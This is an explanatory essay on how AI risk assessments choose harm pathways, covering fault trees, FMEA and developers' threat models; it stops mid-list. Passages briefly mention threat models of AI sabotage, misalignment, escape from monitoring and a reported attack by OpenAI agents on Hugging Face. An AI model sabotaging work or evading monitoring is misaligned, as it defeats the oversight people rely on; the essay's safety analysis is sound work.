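# Which Harm Pathways an AI Risk Assessment Must Cover

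## What a scenario set is and what happens when a pathway is missing

A risk assessment of an AI system is a study of the ways the system could lead to harm, how likely each is, and how bad the outcome would be. Developers use these assessments to decide whether to release a model and with which safeguards. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also calls for signatories to model systemic risks, as Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) note in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. Each assessment is based on a scenario set, which is a list of ways harm could come about. Each entry is a harm pathway, a causal chain that runs from a source of danger, through one or more events, to a harm.

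A pathway missing from the list gets no estimate and usually no safeguard, and the total risk is calculated as if the pathway's probability were zero. The textbook chapter *Risk Identification* likewise notes that nobody manages a risk that nobody has identified. It also warns that listing as many risks as possible can be a mistake, because an analyst needs the right risks at a workable level of detail, which means someone has to choose which ones to include.

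### Risk as a set of triplets

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, split the question "what is the risk?" into three. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? One answer to all three is a triplet: a scenario s, its probability p and a measure x of the damage. The risk is the whole set of them:

R = {⟨sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ⟩}, i = 1, 2, …, N

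This definition makes risk a table, and Kaplan and Garrick resisted reducing it to one number. The familiar formula, probability times consequence, gives the same answer for the certain loss of one life and a one-in-a-million chance of losing a million lives, though few people would treat the two alike.

Each entry in the table is a category. In Kaplan and Garrick's example, "pipe break" covers breaks of many kinds and sizes, each with slightly different damage. A broad entry can therefore seem to cover a pathway when the probability beside it fits only some of the cases in that category.

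In a later talk, *The Words of Risk Analysis*, Kaplan (1997) said that the set should be complete, containing all the possible scenarios, "or at least all the important ones". This qualification is sensible but awkward, because an analyst can't tell which scenarios are important without some idea of their probability and damage, which the assessment is supposed to find out.

### The category for everything else

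Kaplan and Garrick paraphrased a common criticism of the Reactor Safety Study, a large assessment of accidents at American nuclear plants that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Critics argued that the number of possible scenarios is infinite and any list is finite, so they worried about the accidents nobody had thought of and would never trust the result.

They accepted the point about lists but rejected the conclusion that nobody should build reactors, because any alternative also needs a risk assessment, and that assessment will have gaps too. This reply is fair, but it works best when the gaps are of similar size, and a new technology with a short record may well have larger gaps than the older technology it would replace.

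Their practical answer was to add a single category, N+1, to hold all scenarios not otherwise on the list. This makes the set logically complete and turns the complaint into a question of what probability to assign to the extra category. That probability, together with the damage that might follow, is the residual risk from unlisted pathways. Students still learn this method, which appears in TU Delft's online textbook *Probabilistic Risk Analysis*.

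Kaplan and Garrick proposed to estimate the extra category with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. The evidence always includes the fact that no scenario in this category has happened yet, since it would otherwise already be on the list. If unlisted accidents arrive at random at an average rate of f per year, the chance of a clean record over T years is e^(−fT). Ten clean years nearly rule out a rate of one accident a year, which would produce such a record only about 5 times in 100,000. They are only weak evidence against a rate of one a century, which would produce the same record 90% of the time. For an AI model that has been in service for six months, even a rate of one accident a year would leave a clean record about 61% of the time.

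The method also relies on the assumption that somebody would have noticed the event. This is reasonable for a damaged reactor core, but less so for a slightly wrong dose or an unfair refusal of credit, which can happen many times before anyone connects the cases.

Many assessments of AI systems do not address this question. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) criticize current methods for often relying on selective testing and undocumented assumptions about which risks to prioritize. To account for risks that nobody can foresee, they recommend including an ample buffer in the estimate, a rougher version of category N+1.

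### From hazard to harm

A hazard is a potential source of harm. In an AI system it may be a capability, a fault or a way of using the system. In Kaplan and Garrick's illustration, the ocean is a hazard to everyone who crosses it but a great risk only to the person in a rowboat, because passengers on a large liner have better safeguards. Touzet and colleagues apply the distinction to AI, treating a model's score on a test of dangerous capabilities as an input to a risk estimate. Developers who stop at the score have measured a hazard but still lack the pathway, which consists of who uses the capability, against what target, past which safeguards and with what result.

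A hazard leads to harm through events that include the success or failure of barriers. In a course example from Haugen and Rausand's *Risk Assessment*, one barrier, a shutdown system, fails to cut off the flow of gas to a pipe joint, and the gas ignites. The next barrier, the firefighting system, works as intended and puts the fire out within about an hour. Nobody is hurt, but the damage stops production for 20 days.

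This is a partial failure, which means that a system loses some of its function or protection, or that a pathway runs only part of its course. An analyst who lists only fatal accidents would leave this one out and so would not record that the shutdown system sometimes fails.

### AND, OR and the smallest sufficient group

Some harms happen only when several conditions hold at once, which engineers write as AND. For example, a wrong answer from a chatbot reaches a customer if the model produces it AND the filter lets it through. Other harms can result from any one of several causes, which engineers write as OR. The chatbot goes offline if its server fails OR its network connection does.

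Once an analyst writes a harm in these terms, they can derive its minimal cut sets with simple algebra. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) defines a minimal cut set as a smallest combination of basic events (component failures and human errors, for instance) that brings about the unwanted outcome. "Smallest" means that without any one of these events, the rest are not enough to cause the outcome. A minimal cut set with only one event is a single point of failure.

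*Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) works through a small example that shows why the number of faults in a cut set matters. A pump fills a pressure tank in 60 seconds. A pressure switch should then stop the pump, and a timer should shut the system down if the switch sticks. The tank ruptures if the pump keeps running. The analysis yields five minimal cut sets. Two contain a single fault each: a defect in the tank itself, and the failure of a relay in the pump's power supply. The other three each pair a stuck pressure switch with one further fault, such as a failed timer.

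The switch and the timer are the least reliable parts, each with a failure probability of 1 in 10,000. But they cause a rupture only if both fail, which has a probability of 1 in 100 million. The relay is more reliable, with a failure probability of 3 in 100,000, but the switch and the timer both act through it, so neither can stop the pump if the relay's contacts stick. The relay accounts for 86% of the probability of rupture, the defective tank for 14%, and the joint failure of the switch and timer for less than 0.1%.

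Vesely and colleagues had often set this case as a classroom exercise. The most common mistake was to jump straight from the ruptured tank to the pressure switch. Students who did this missed the relay and so left most of the risk off their list, even though the system had only six components.

Two protections that each fail 1 time in 10,000 will both fail 1 time in 100 million only if their failures are independent. A common cause, which is one fault that disables several protections at once, makes the real probability much higher. For example, if an AI model, the filter on its output and the person who reviews that output all depend on the same reference data, an error in the data can get past all three layers of protection. Touzet and colleagues say that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependence.

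The method is limited when the component is a neural network because, as Wisakanto and colleagues point out, analysts cannot divide a modern AI model into parts with known failure rates, as they can a power grid with its transformers and breakers. One workable compromise is to treat the model as a single component and apply the algebra to the filters, data sources, settings and human checks around it.

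### How many things fail, and how large the harm is

Discussions of AI risk often conflate the number of things that must go wrong with the size of the harm. These distinctions are independent, so all four combinations are possible. The examples in the table are invented.

| | Small harm | Large harm |
|---|---|---|
| **One thing fails** | A shop's chatbot draws on an old policy document and gives a customer the wrong deadline. The customer loses a refund. | Someone enters a wrong threshold in a fraud-detection model. A welfare agency stops payments to 300,000 households for a month. |
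| **Several things fail together** | A translation model garbles a care instruction and the nurse who checks it misses the mistake. One patient has a day of nausea. | A model that balances a power grid issues a wrong command while the automatic limiter is off for repair, and the operator misreads the alarm. A region loses power for days. |

The confusion is understandable, because engineers put several barriers in front of the harms they fear most. Vesely and colleagues recommend designs in which the conditions closest to the accident are joined by AND, so that no single event can cause it. Where designers have followed that advice, the large accidents that remain tend to need several failures. This pattern results from the design, so it holds only where somebody has built the barriers and kept them independent. The household in the upper right cell had no second barrier. Its loss is modest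 next to a blackout, but the total is large because one setting governed every payment.

Published work on advanced AI leans towards large harms. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) finds that safety cases for the most capable AI models often focus on catastrophic risks, whereas safety engineers typically start by identifying hazards and hazardous events. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) also focuses on catastrophic risks, but cautions that these may be intertwined with other risks and that assessing them in isolation may not give the full picture. Its definition of a risk source, taken from an international standard, covers causes that act "alone or in combination", so a single failure can qualify.

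### When the AI system supplies one step

An AI system's contribution to a pathway can also be partial, meaning that the system supplies or speeds up one step while people or other tools supply the rest. For example, a fraudster who needs a list of targets, a persuasive message and an account to receive the money might use a language model only to write the message. The model can do this without malfunctioning, so a search for faulty components could miss the pathway.

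The harm still depends on the model, as an example with invented figures illustrates. Suppose a handwritten message persuades one target in 100 and a message from the model persuades three in 100. If the other steps stay the same, successful frauds triple. The model's contribution is the additional frauds, so an analyst who blames it for every fraud overstates its effect. Dropping the pathway because the model "only" writes text treats that contribution as zero.

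For such cases, Touzet and colleagues describe a method in which experts estimate how likely a step is to succeed, based on what tests have shown about the model's capability. They warn that data on how often the harm occurs without AI may be missing, and that attempts are rarely independent because attackers learn from failed ones.

### An invented example with numbers

Suppose an AI system prepares 10 million prescriptions a year and a pharmacist checks each one. The system makes an error in one of every 1,000 prescriptions, or 10,000 a year. The pharmacist misses one error in 50, so 200 reach patients. Suppose also that the system and the pharmacist consult the same drug database, and an outdated entry misleads both of them once in 10,000 prescriptions, so another 1,000 errors reach patients. If the two groups of errors do not overlap and every error that reaches a patient does harm, there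 are 1,200 harmful errors a year.

The first pathway is a minimal cut set with two members, a model error and a missed check, which must both occur. The second has one member, the outdated database, which is both a single point of failure and a common cause. An assessor who lists only the combined failure of model and pharmacist counts 200 of the 1,200 harmful errors, or one sixth.

An entry on the list already describes the database case, since there too the system was wrong and the pharmacist did not notice, so such an assessor might object that the case is covered. But the entry's probability is wrong, because the figure of 200 comes from multiplying two separate error rates as if they were independent.

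The missing pathway would also distort decisions. If the pharmacist became twice as careful and missed only one error in 100, an assessor using the short list would predict half as much harm, but the real total would fall by only about 8%, from 1,200 to 1,100. Keeping the database current could prevent up to 1,000 harmful errors, but nobody working from the short list would have a reason to suggest it. An assessor might also set a severity threshold, which is a size of harm below which pathways do not count. Because each error harms one patient, a threshold of 50 casualties in a single event, for example, would exclude both pathways.

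The proportions depend on the chosen figures. If the database misled both checks only once in a million prescriptions, the missing pathway would account for 10 of 210 harmful errors. If it misled both once in 50,000 prescriptions, the two pathways would contribute equally. No one can know which pathway contributes more in a real system without first considering that the database could mislead both checks.

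The pathways an assessor thinks of depend partly on where the search begins. Kaplan called finding scenarios part science and in large part art. Some analysts start from a catastrophe and work backwards to its causes, others start from each component and ask what its failure would do, and others start from the whole system and the interactions within it. They disagree about whether severe harm usually needs several failures together, how large a harm must be to count, and how to tell whether a scenario set is complete.

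## Starting from catastrophe and working backwards

One way to choose a set of scenarios is to start with a few outcomes so bad that preventing them takes priority, then work backwards to whatever could cause them. The companies that build the most capable AI models generally start this way. For example, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, examines four threat models in its *Risk Report* of February 2026. A threat model is a developer's account of who or what could cause a given harm, by which steps and with what help from AI.

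Two of the four pathways involve chemical and biological weapons. People with few resources might use a model to obtain known weapons, and better-resourced teams might use one to develop new weapons. The third is sabotage by a model with wide access inside an organization. The fourth is research automated so fast that it disrupts the balance of power or, if AI systems have dangerous goals of their own, leads to catastrophe.

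### Why keep the list short

The simplest reason is that effort is limited. Anthropic expects to build stronger safeguards by giving a few risks extra attention than by "spreading ourselves thin" over many, and expects part of that work to help with other risks. For example, security that keeps thieves from copying a model guards against every harm they could do with it.

Expected loss may also be concentrated in the worst outcomes. The total expected loss adds up probability times damage over all scenarios:

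E = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ

Suppose, with invented figures, that one pathway has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing 10 million people, and that 200 lesser pathways each kill one person a year on average. The catastrophic pathway accounts for 1,000 of the 1,200 deaths expected each year. An assessor who studied only that pathway, out of 201, would cover 83% of the expected deaths.

This argument depends on the first probability. If the true chance is 1 in a million, the catastrophic pathway accounts for 10 of 210 expected deaths, about 5%, and the same short list leaves out nearly all the expected deaths. No accident record can show which probability is closer to the truth. Anthropic says it sometimes makes rough estimates of expected damages and at other times reasons informally.

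A better argument is that a catastrophe may leave no chance to try again. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that older high-risk industries became safer by learning from accidents, but some harms from AI could be too large or too permanent for this approach. By contrast, a shop whose chatbot gives customers the wrong refund deadline can correct the document and pay them back, as long as somebody notices the error.

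A narrow threat model is also easier to test and act on than "the model causes harm", which is too vague to design a test for. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective July 2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, is a model that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a chemical or biological weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. With this threshold, testers know whom to recruit and what to compare, and managers know which filters, access controls and security measures they must keep in place.

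A developer can leave a harm off this list and still work on it. Anthropic points to its Usage Policy and to research on child safety, political bias, self-harm, users' delusions, jobs and cyberattacks. These do less than a risk assessment. A usage policy restricts what customers may do, so it does little about a model that gives a wrong answer to a customer who follows every rule. For threat models on the list, Anthropic promises to analyze the risk that remains after its safeguards, but researching a topic does not by itself oblige anyone to do this. Some harms may be too small for the list and also fall outside both the policy and the research.

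### From a top event to a capability threshold

A fault tree starts from an outcome, which engineers call the top event. The analyst first describes it precisely enough that two people would agree on whether it had happened. "An attack on the power grid" is too vague. A usable description, invented here as an example, is "a region of a million people loses electricity for more than 72 hours because someone without specialist training used an AI model to attack the grid."

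Next the analyst asks what would be enough to bring this about, going back only one step at a time. Skipping steps is how students missed the relay in the pressure-tank exercise. The analyst then puts the same question to each answer, until every branch ends in something that somebody can measure or at least estimate. For the blackout, a small tree might look like this:

- **The region loses power for more than 72 hours.** This requires all of the following:
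  - An untrained person attempts the attack.
  - The model gives that person effective help, which requires both:
    - the model has the capability, AND
    - the safeguards fail, because the filter lets the requests through OR the attacker has a stolen copy of the model with no filter.
  - The grid's own defenses fail.
  - Engineers need more than 72 hours to restore power.

This tree has two minimal cut sets. Both contain an attempt, the model's capability, failed grid defenses and a slow repair. The fifth member is a failed filter in one set and a stolen copy in the other.

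Developers can rely heavily on testing the capability because it belongs to both sets. If the model cannot give useful help with the attack, neither combination can occur, so one negative result rules out every path in the tree. Stelling and colleagues call this an inability argument. The other branches are harder for a developer to measure because they involve factors such as repair times, which depend on the grid company.

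Once a model has the capability, the analyst has to assess the safeguards. Suppose that ten untrained people a year attempt the attack, and that without the model each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. That would cause an average of one blackout every 1,000 years. If tests suggest that the model's help raises each person's chance to 1 in 500, the average becomes one every 50 years. Suppose a filter then denies help to 95% of the attackers, who do no better than they would have without the model. The rate falls to about one blackout every 510 years, which is still nearly twice the rate without the model.

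A capability threshold is the level of capability at which the developer must have such a filter or another protection in place. Stelling and colleagues describe this as an if-then rule: if an indicator of risk reaches one level, an indicator of control must reach another. They want developers to justify each pair of levels with a risk model, as the blackout figures do here for a filter that stops 95% of attackers.

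A causal chain is a simpler tool for the same job. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, applies it to six risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons
- cyber offense
- sudden loss of control over AI
- gradual loss of control over AI
- environmental risk
- geopolitical risk

For each risk, Chin names a hazard, an event and a consequence, then draws a flowchart of the steps between them for an example scenario. In the CBRN case, the hazard is a model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin treats the capability as a hazard because the same knowledge of biology is useful in medical research.

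A chain is quicker to draw than a tree, but it follows one example, so it can omit other routes to the same outcome. Chin's CBRN flowchart covers only biological weapons.

### What working backwards cannot find

The blackout tree includes only things that help cause the blackout. Suppose the same model also handles accounts for an electricity company and wrongly disconnects 4,000 households in winter. Even an analyst with unlimited time and perfect data would never reach this event by extending the tree, because it does not lead to the blackout at the top of the tree. Adding more top events helps only with the pathways that lead to those events.

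The wording of the top event also excludes pathways. A grid operator might use the model to plan maintenance, and a planning error might black out the same region for the same 72 hours. The tree excludes this accident because the top event mentions an attacker. If the analyst deletes that mention, the planning error becomes a new branch, joined to the attack by OR.

That new branch also means that a poor score on a hacking test no longer rules out every path in the tree. A model can make a planning error without being able to attack anything, and a less capable model may well make more errors.

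Chin distinguishes harms from competence, when a model succeeds at something people do not want, from harms from incompetence, when it fails at something they do want. Chin recommends capability evaluations for harms from competence. For a related reason, Chin avoids the term "threat modeling", which implies that somebody poses the threat, because some AI risks involve no such person.

Working backwards finds single-component and partial failures only if the analyst has first chosen an outcome they lead to and worded it to include accidents. This is a serious limitation for anyone interested in these failures, although the method can sometimes find them very well, as the relay in the pressure tank showed.

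### How developers choose their top events

Anthropic's policy requires each Risk Report to state the criteria for choosing threat models. In an appendix to the February report, Anthropic says that it prioritizes threats that are both likely and potentially very damaging, and in which AI plays a clear role beyond that of other technologies. It ranks a kind of attack lower if such attacks have historically been rare or fairly harmless, unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to change that. It also considers, among other factors, whether work on one threat would prepare the company for others and how much warning there would be.

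These are sensible ways to rank candidates, but Anthropic does not explain in the appendix how it compiles them. The criteria also leave much to judgment. For instance, Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in its plain sense and covers statutory definitions, such as California's, in separate documents.

A less direct harm, such as sabotage, can qualify for a list of catastrophes, but only because it could help cause one of them. Anthropic reasons that if sabotage made a global catastrophe 50% more likely, its expected harm would be about half that of the catastrophe. If sabotage hypothetically raised the chance of catastrophe from 2% to 3%, for example, the added percentage point would be half of the original two.

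The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lists five criteria that a capability must meet before OpenAI tracks it. OpenAI must be able to measure the capability, and there must be a plausible causal path from it to harm. The harm must be severe, not already possible without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The last criterion would rule out many harms that build up slowly and can still be remedied.

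When Google DeepMind introduced its *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024, it said that it looks for the paths by which a model could cause severe harm in high-risk domains, then works out the minimum capability a model would need to play a role in that harm. This is close to the fault-tree method, and "play a role" includes partial contributions.

The three companies look for the same sort of outcome but do not arrive at the same list.

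| Outcome | Anthropic (August 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical or biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | No | Yes | Yes |
| Automated AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI acting against its developer's intentions | Yes | As a research topic | Yes, with an exploratory approach |
| Large-scale manipulation of people | No | No | Yes |

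The manipulation row shows most clearly that frameworks differ on which harms to cover. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework and left it to the company's rules on model behavior and use. Five months later Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework. Chin notes that the European Union's code of practice also counts harmful manipulation among its four systemic risks, along with cyber offense, CBRN weapons and loss of control.

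The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds Anthropic's omission of cyberattacks odd. He understands the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own, but thinks that in practice a developer has to deal with them. When companies with similar products disagree about whether to include cyberattacks and manipulation, something besides the criteria must also be affecting their choices.

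Chin's own list has a related weakness. Chin included CBRN weapons, cyber offense and sudden loss of control because AI developers already base their capability assessments on them, and included the other three because they have distinct characteristics and a growing number of people consider them credible. Choosing pathways this way is reasonable for organizing a discussion, but agreement between such a list and the developers' lists is weak evidence that either is complete.

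### What Anthropic changed between February and August

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has three threat models instead of four. The reduction is smaller than it looks because Anthropic now treats chemical and biological weapons together, and its policy still has separate thresholds for known and novel kinds. A wording change in another threat model could matter more.

In February Anthropic called this threat model "sabotage". It gave the example of a model that distorts the findings of safety research, whether "inadvertently" or because it has dangerous goals, and listed innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations among the possible causes. In August Anthropic changed the title to "misalignment in high-stakes settings". The new definition, as quoted in the LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, omits the word "inadvertently". According to Mowshowitz, the scenario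 explicitly excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes.

On that reading, the scenario covered a model that ruins a safety experiment through a plain error in February but no longer did in August, although the damage could be the same. The words about an attacker in the blackout example impose the same restriction. Mowshowitz objects that the recent failures at OpenAI, which led up to its agents' attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, mostly involved incidental harm.

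The definition also broadened from a higher risk of future "catastrophic outcomes" in February to "significantly harmful outcomes" in August, so a less severe consequence can now count, provided it comes from misalignment. The eight pathways Anthropic examines under this heading stayed essentially the same. They cover interference with safety research, influence on future models, escape from monitoring, and harm inside other AI companies and governments.

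Anthropic also narrowed its threshold for novel weapons. The threshold now describes a model that can stand in for the scarce human experts whose absence is the main barrier to developing such weapons. Anthropic (2026) says in its public log of policy changes that it revised the threshold in May to track the threat more closely. Mowshowitz accepts that replacing experts is the primary scenario but worries about looking only at that path. In a fault tree, the threshold would now cover only one branch, so a model that helped by another route might never cross it.

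Anthropic does not claim that its threat models cover everything that could go wrong. In February it wrote that catastrophic risks "are not the only risks we consider important". The LessWrong post also says that the August list is not exhaustive, and gives false information and mass job losses as examples of what the list leaves out. Anthropic's August claim of sufficient coverage applies only to the eight misalignment pathways.

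### How the frameworks score on finding risks

In 2025, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

The median score for risk identification was 16%. Risk identification includes classifying known risks, searching for unknown ones, and risk modeling, which is working out how a risk could lead to actual harm. A company that adopted the best practices found among its peers would score 47%. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from companies not doing what a competitor already does.

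Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. Stelling and colleagues found that the frameworks tend to concentrate on predefined categories, such as CBRN weapons and cyber offense, and lack a process for detecting new threats. One would expect this from working backwards, because if a company begins with a fixed set of top events, no later step prompts anyone to ask what else could happen.

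All 12 companies also scored below 25% on defining how much risk they will accept. Without a defined limit, analysts cannot use a fault tree to settle a decision. In the blackout example, an analyst could calculate one blackout in 510 years and still not be able to say whether the filter was good enough.

Stelling and colleagues based their scores on whether a commitment appeared in a document, which may differ from what a company does, and they did not judge the quality of the commitments. They acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgment and that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They scored Anthropic before it rewrote its policy in February 2026, so its 34% applies to an older version.

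### Do developers choose what they can measure?

Developers may also select threats because they have tests for them. OpenAI explicitly requires that the threats it selects be measurable. Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers any field in which fast progress could threaten international security, including energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. But for now it evaluates only AI research, partly because it finds this "more tractable to assess" than the others.

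The developers can fairly reply that a threshold nobody can measure cannot trigger a safeguard, and that a vague promise to watch for everything may protect people less than a test with consequences. OpenAI keeps some harder cases, such as long-range autonomy, in separate research categories until it can track them properly. But these categories have no thresholds that trigger safeguards, so a plausible, severe harm can still have no effect on a release.

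Anthropic also gives reasons besides convenience for focusing on AI research. AI research probably suits the strengths of current AI systems, and faster progress there could bring on all the other threats sooner. An assessor might choose AI research for the second reason even if it were hard to measure. But that reason does not cover a model that speeds up weapons research without much affecting AI research. Even within AI research, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* faults Anthropic's February argument for overlooking substantial acceleration short of full automation.

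Some of Anthropic's other choices count against the objection. One of its criteria favors prevention for threats that give little early warning, which are often the hardest to measure. It includes novel weapons even though it calls that threat model "inherently uncertain". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic admitted it was less confident in an assessment of Model 2, an unreleased internal model, because its most concrete task-based evaluations no longer registered gains in capability. Anthropic did not drop a threat model for that reason.

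Anthropic's policy even has a trigger for automated research that does not depend on testing particular research tasks. Anthropic will consider the threshold crossed if the pace of AI progress doubles, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to speed up progress further. Measurability therefore seems to affect which threats Anthropic lists less than it affects what Anthropic examines within each one. The threshold for automated research includes energy, robotics and weapons development, but Anthropic's evaluations under it currently cover only AI.

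## Starting from each component and asking what its failure does

An analyst who starts from the parts of the electricity company's system would almost at once reach the 4,000 households that its accounts model wrongly disconnects. One way the model can fail is to mark a paid bill as unpaid, and tracing the effects of that mistake leads to the disconnection. Nobody has to decide beforehand that disconnections matter, whereas an analyst who builds a fault tree for a blackout never reaches these households.

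The main argument for working from the bottom up is that the analyst lists every part, asks how each could fail and what would follow, and only then decides which failures deserve attention.

### Why start with single failures

Single failures are easy to list. A system with 30 parts has 30 to examine individually, but 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three.

Single points of failure are also often more likely to cause harm than combinations of failures. Suppose each of the 30 parts has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others. If one part can cause the harm alone, the yearly chance that it does is 1 in 1,000. The chance that two or more parts fail in the same year is only about 4 in 10,000. That one part is therefore more likely to cause the harm than all the combinations together, even if any two failures would be enough to cause it.

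This advantage disappears when the parts are unreliable. If each has a 1 in 100 chance of failing in a given year, two or more fail in about 3.6% of years, compared with 1% for the single part. AI models may well make mistakes that often, so the argument works better for databases, settings and access rights than for the model itself.

Some failures that a bottom-up search would look for have already happened. Air Canada's chatbot gave inaccurate information about bereavement fares, and a Deloitte Australia report for the government contained nonexistent references and a fabricated court quotation, apparently generated by AI. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) classes both as primarily failures of a technical component. Neither leads to a catastrophe on the developers' lists.

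The drawback of this method is a long list full of trivial entries, which Anthropic wants to avoid by concentrating on a few threats. But analysts don't have to study every failure they list in depth. They can strike out a trivial entry in a minute and still leave a record that somebody considered it.

### Failure mode and effects analysis, step by step

The standard tool for this search is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). Engineers have used it since the 1940s, including on the space shuttle and American nuclear plants. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, describe seven steps:

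1. List the parts of the system, or the steps of a process, and what each should do.
2. For each one, list the failure modes, which are the ways it could go wrong.
3. Identify the effect of each failure and rate its severity from 1 to 10.
4. Identify the cause and rate how often it is likely to occur from 1 to 10.
5. Identify the controls that could reveal the failure and rate detection from 1 to 10.
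6. Multiply the three ratings to get a risk priority number.
7. Recommend actions, starting with the highest numbers.

In the third step, it helps to separate the local effect, which is what happens to the failed part and the parts next to it, from the system effect, which is what happens to the people who rely on the whole system. An analyst who starts with the system effect can easily overlook a barrier between the failure and those people, or a second part that the same failure disables.

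A high number is bad on all three scales, including detection, which newcomers may not expect. *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) used the car industry's scales, on which a detection rating of 10 means the control is least likely to catch the failure.

They also sorted failure modes by type. A part can lose its function completely, perform it only partially, do too much of it, get worse at it over time, or do something unintended. An analyst who checks every part for each type has to consider partial failure every time, even where total failure seems the obvious worry.

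Three rows for the system that prepares prescriptions for a pharmacist might look like this. The allergy filter is new to the example, and the ratings are invented.

| Part | Failure mode | Local effect | System effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Writes a wrong dose | A wrong prescription goes to the pharmacist | If the pharmacist misses it, the patient takes the wrong dose | 8 | 4 | 7 | 224 |
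| Allergy filter | Recognizes allergies only in notes written in English (a partial failure) | The filter passes an unsuitable drug when the allergy note is in Portuguese | If the pharmacist misses it, the patient has an allergic reaction | 9 | 1 | 10 | 90 |
| Drug database | Contains an outdated entry | The model and the pharmacist both read the wrong dose | The patient takes the wrong dose | 8 | 1 | 10 | 80 |

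*Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) gives the ranges for the last two ratings. Its occurrence scale runs from failures in fewer than 0.01% of cases to failures in more than 5%. Its detection scale runs from a chance of less than 1 in 10,000 that a failure goes unnoticed to a chance of more than 1 in 5. Both scales are rated from 1 to 10, and each step up roughly doubles the probability.

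### Why the risk priority number can mislead

Multiplying the scores to get a risk priority number ranks the model's wrong doses first and the outdated database last, although the database harms the most patients. Its errors harm 1,000 patients a year, while the model's harm 200. The filter harms 125 if it lets through an unsuitable drug once in 20,000 prescriptions and the pharmacist misses a quarter of these.

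This happens because the rating scales distort the underlying probabilities. The model's failures are ten times as frequent as the database's, but their occurrence ratings, 4 and 1, only quadruple the model's product. The distortion is worse for detection, where ratings of 10 for the database and 7 for the model raise the database's product by only 43%, although the pharmacist misses every error from the shared database and just one in 50 of the model's. An analyst who has estimates of the probabilities should multiply those instead of the ratings.

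A similar problem appears in Rismani and colleagues' 2023 study of a text-to-image model. One component was a filter meant to remove sensitive records from the training data. Losing this filter completely had a severity of 10 but a risk priority number of only 80, while filtering out too much, which leaves the training set too small, had a severity of 8 but a risk priority number of 112.

This order is defensible if the control works, because the development team checks before training that somebody has filtered the data. But the low score for complete loss depends on that one check, and a manager who sees only the final ranking would not know it. The partial failure, in which the filter runs but misses some sensitive records, scored highest of the three at 315. Its score was almost four times that of complete loss because the analysts judged it more likely and harder to notice.

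The ratings are also matters of judgment. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) rates the severity of failures in AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps), but describes these ratings as illustrative and not empirically validated. Its severity criteria include how easily somebody could detect the failure before harm occurs, so an analyst who multiplied such a rating by a separate detection score would count detectability twice.

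Better data would help with the ratings. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) reviews attempts to predict them with machine learning, including one that used 1,532 recorded failures. A newly released AI system has no such record. Until it does, analysts would do better to review every high-severity row, whatever its risk priority number, and use that number at most to decide what to look at next.

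### The single failure criterion

Nuclear and aviation regulators avoid part of this problem by not asking how likely the first failure is. Under the single failure criterion, designers must show that the system can still perform its safety function if any one part fails. American nuclear rules count several failures with one cause as a single failure. European rules for large aircraft require that catastrophic conditions be extremely improbable and that no single failure lead to one.

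In the prescription system, the database fails this criterion because one outdated entry misleads both the model and the pharmacist, leaving no protection. The designers would have to give the pharmacist an independent source, even if they believed outdated entries were very rare. The English-only filter passes only if the pharmacist can read the notes that the filter cannot.

The model's wrong doses pass the criterion because it lets designers assume that everything else works, including the pharmacist. In practice, the pharmacist misses some of them, and patients are harmed. The criterion therefore cannot replace an estimate of how often protections fail, and was never meant to. Touzet and colleagues looked at five industries, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that all five combine fixed guarantees against unacceptable events with probabilistic assessment of other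 risks.

They recommend the same combination for advanced AI, but acknowledge that nobody understands the inside of current models well enough to give strong guarantees about them. This is a serious obstacle to proving that a model will not fail, but less of one to applying the single failure criterion, because the analyst doesn't need to know the model's error rate. The analyst can assume that the model produces the worst output it could and ask which other part would stop it. If none would, the model is a single point of failure.

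### What counts as a component

An analyst can apply all this only to parts that are on the inventory. Pan and colleagues treat a deployed AI system as a combination of data, software, tools, memory, permissions and human oversight, with the model as only one part. A usable inventory for most current systems would include at least the following:

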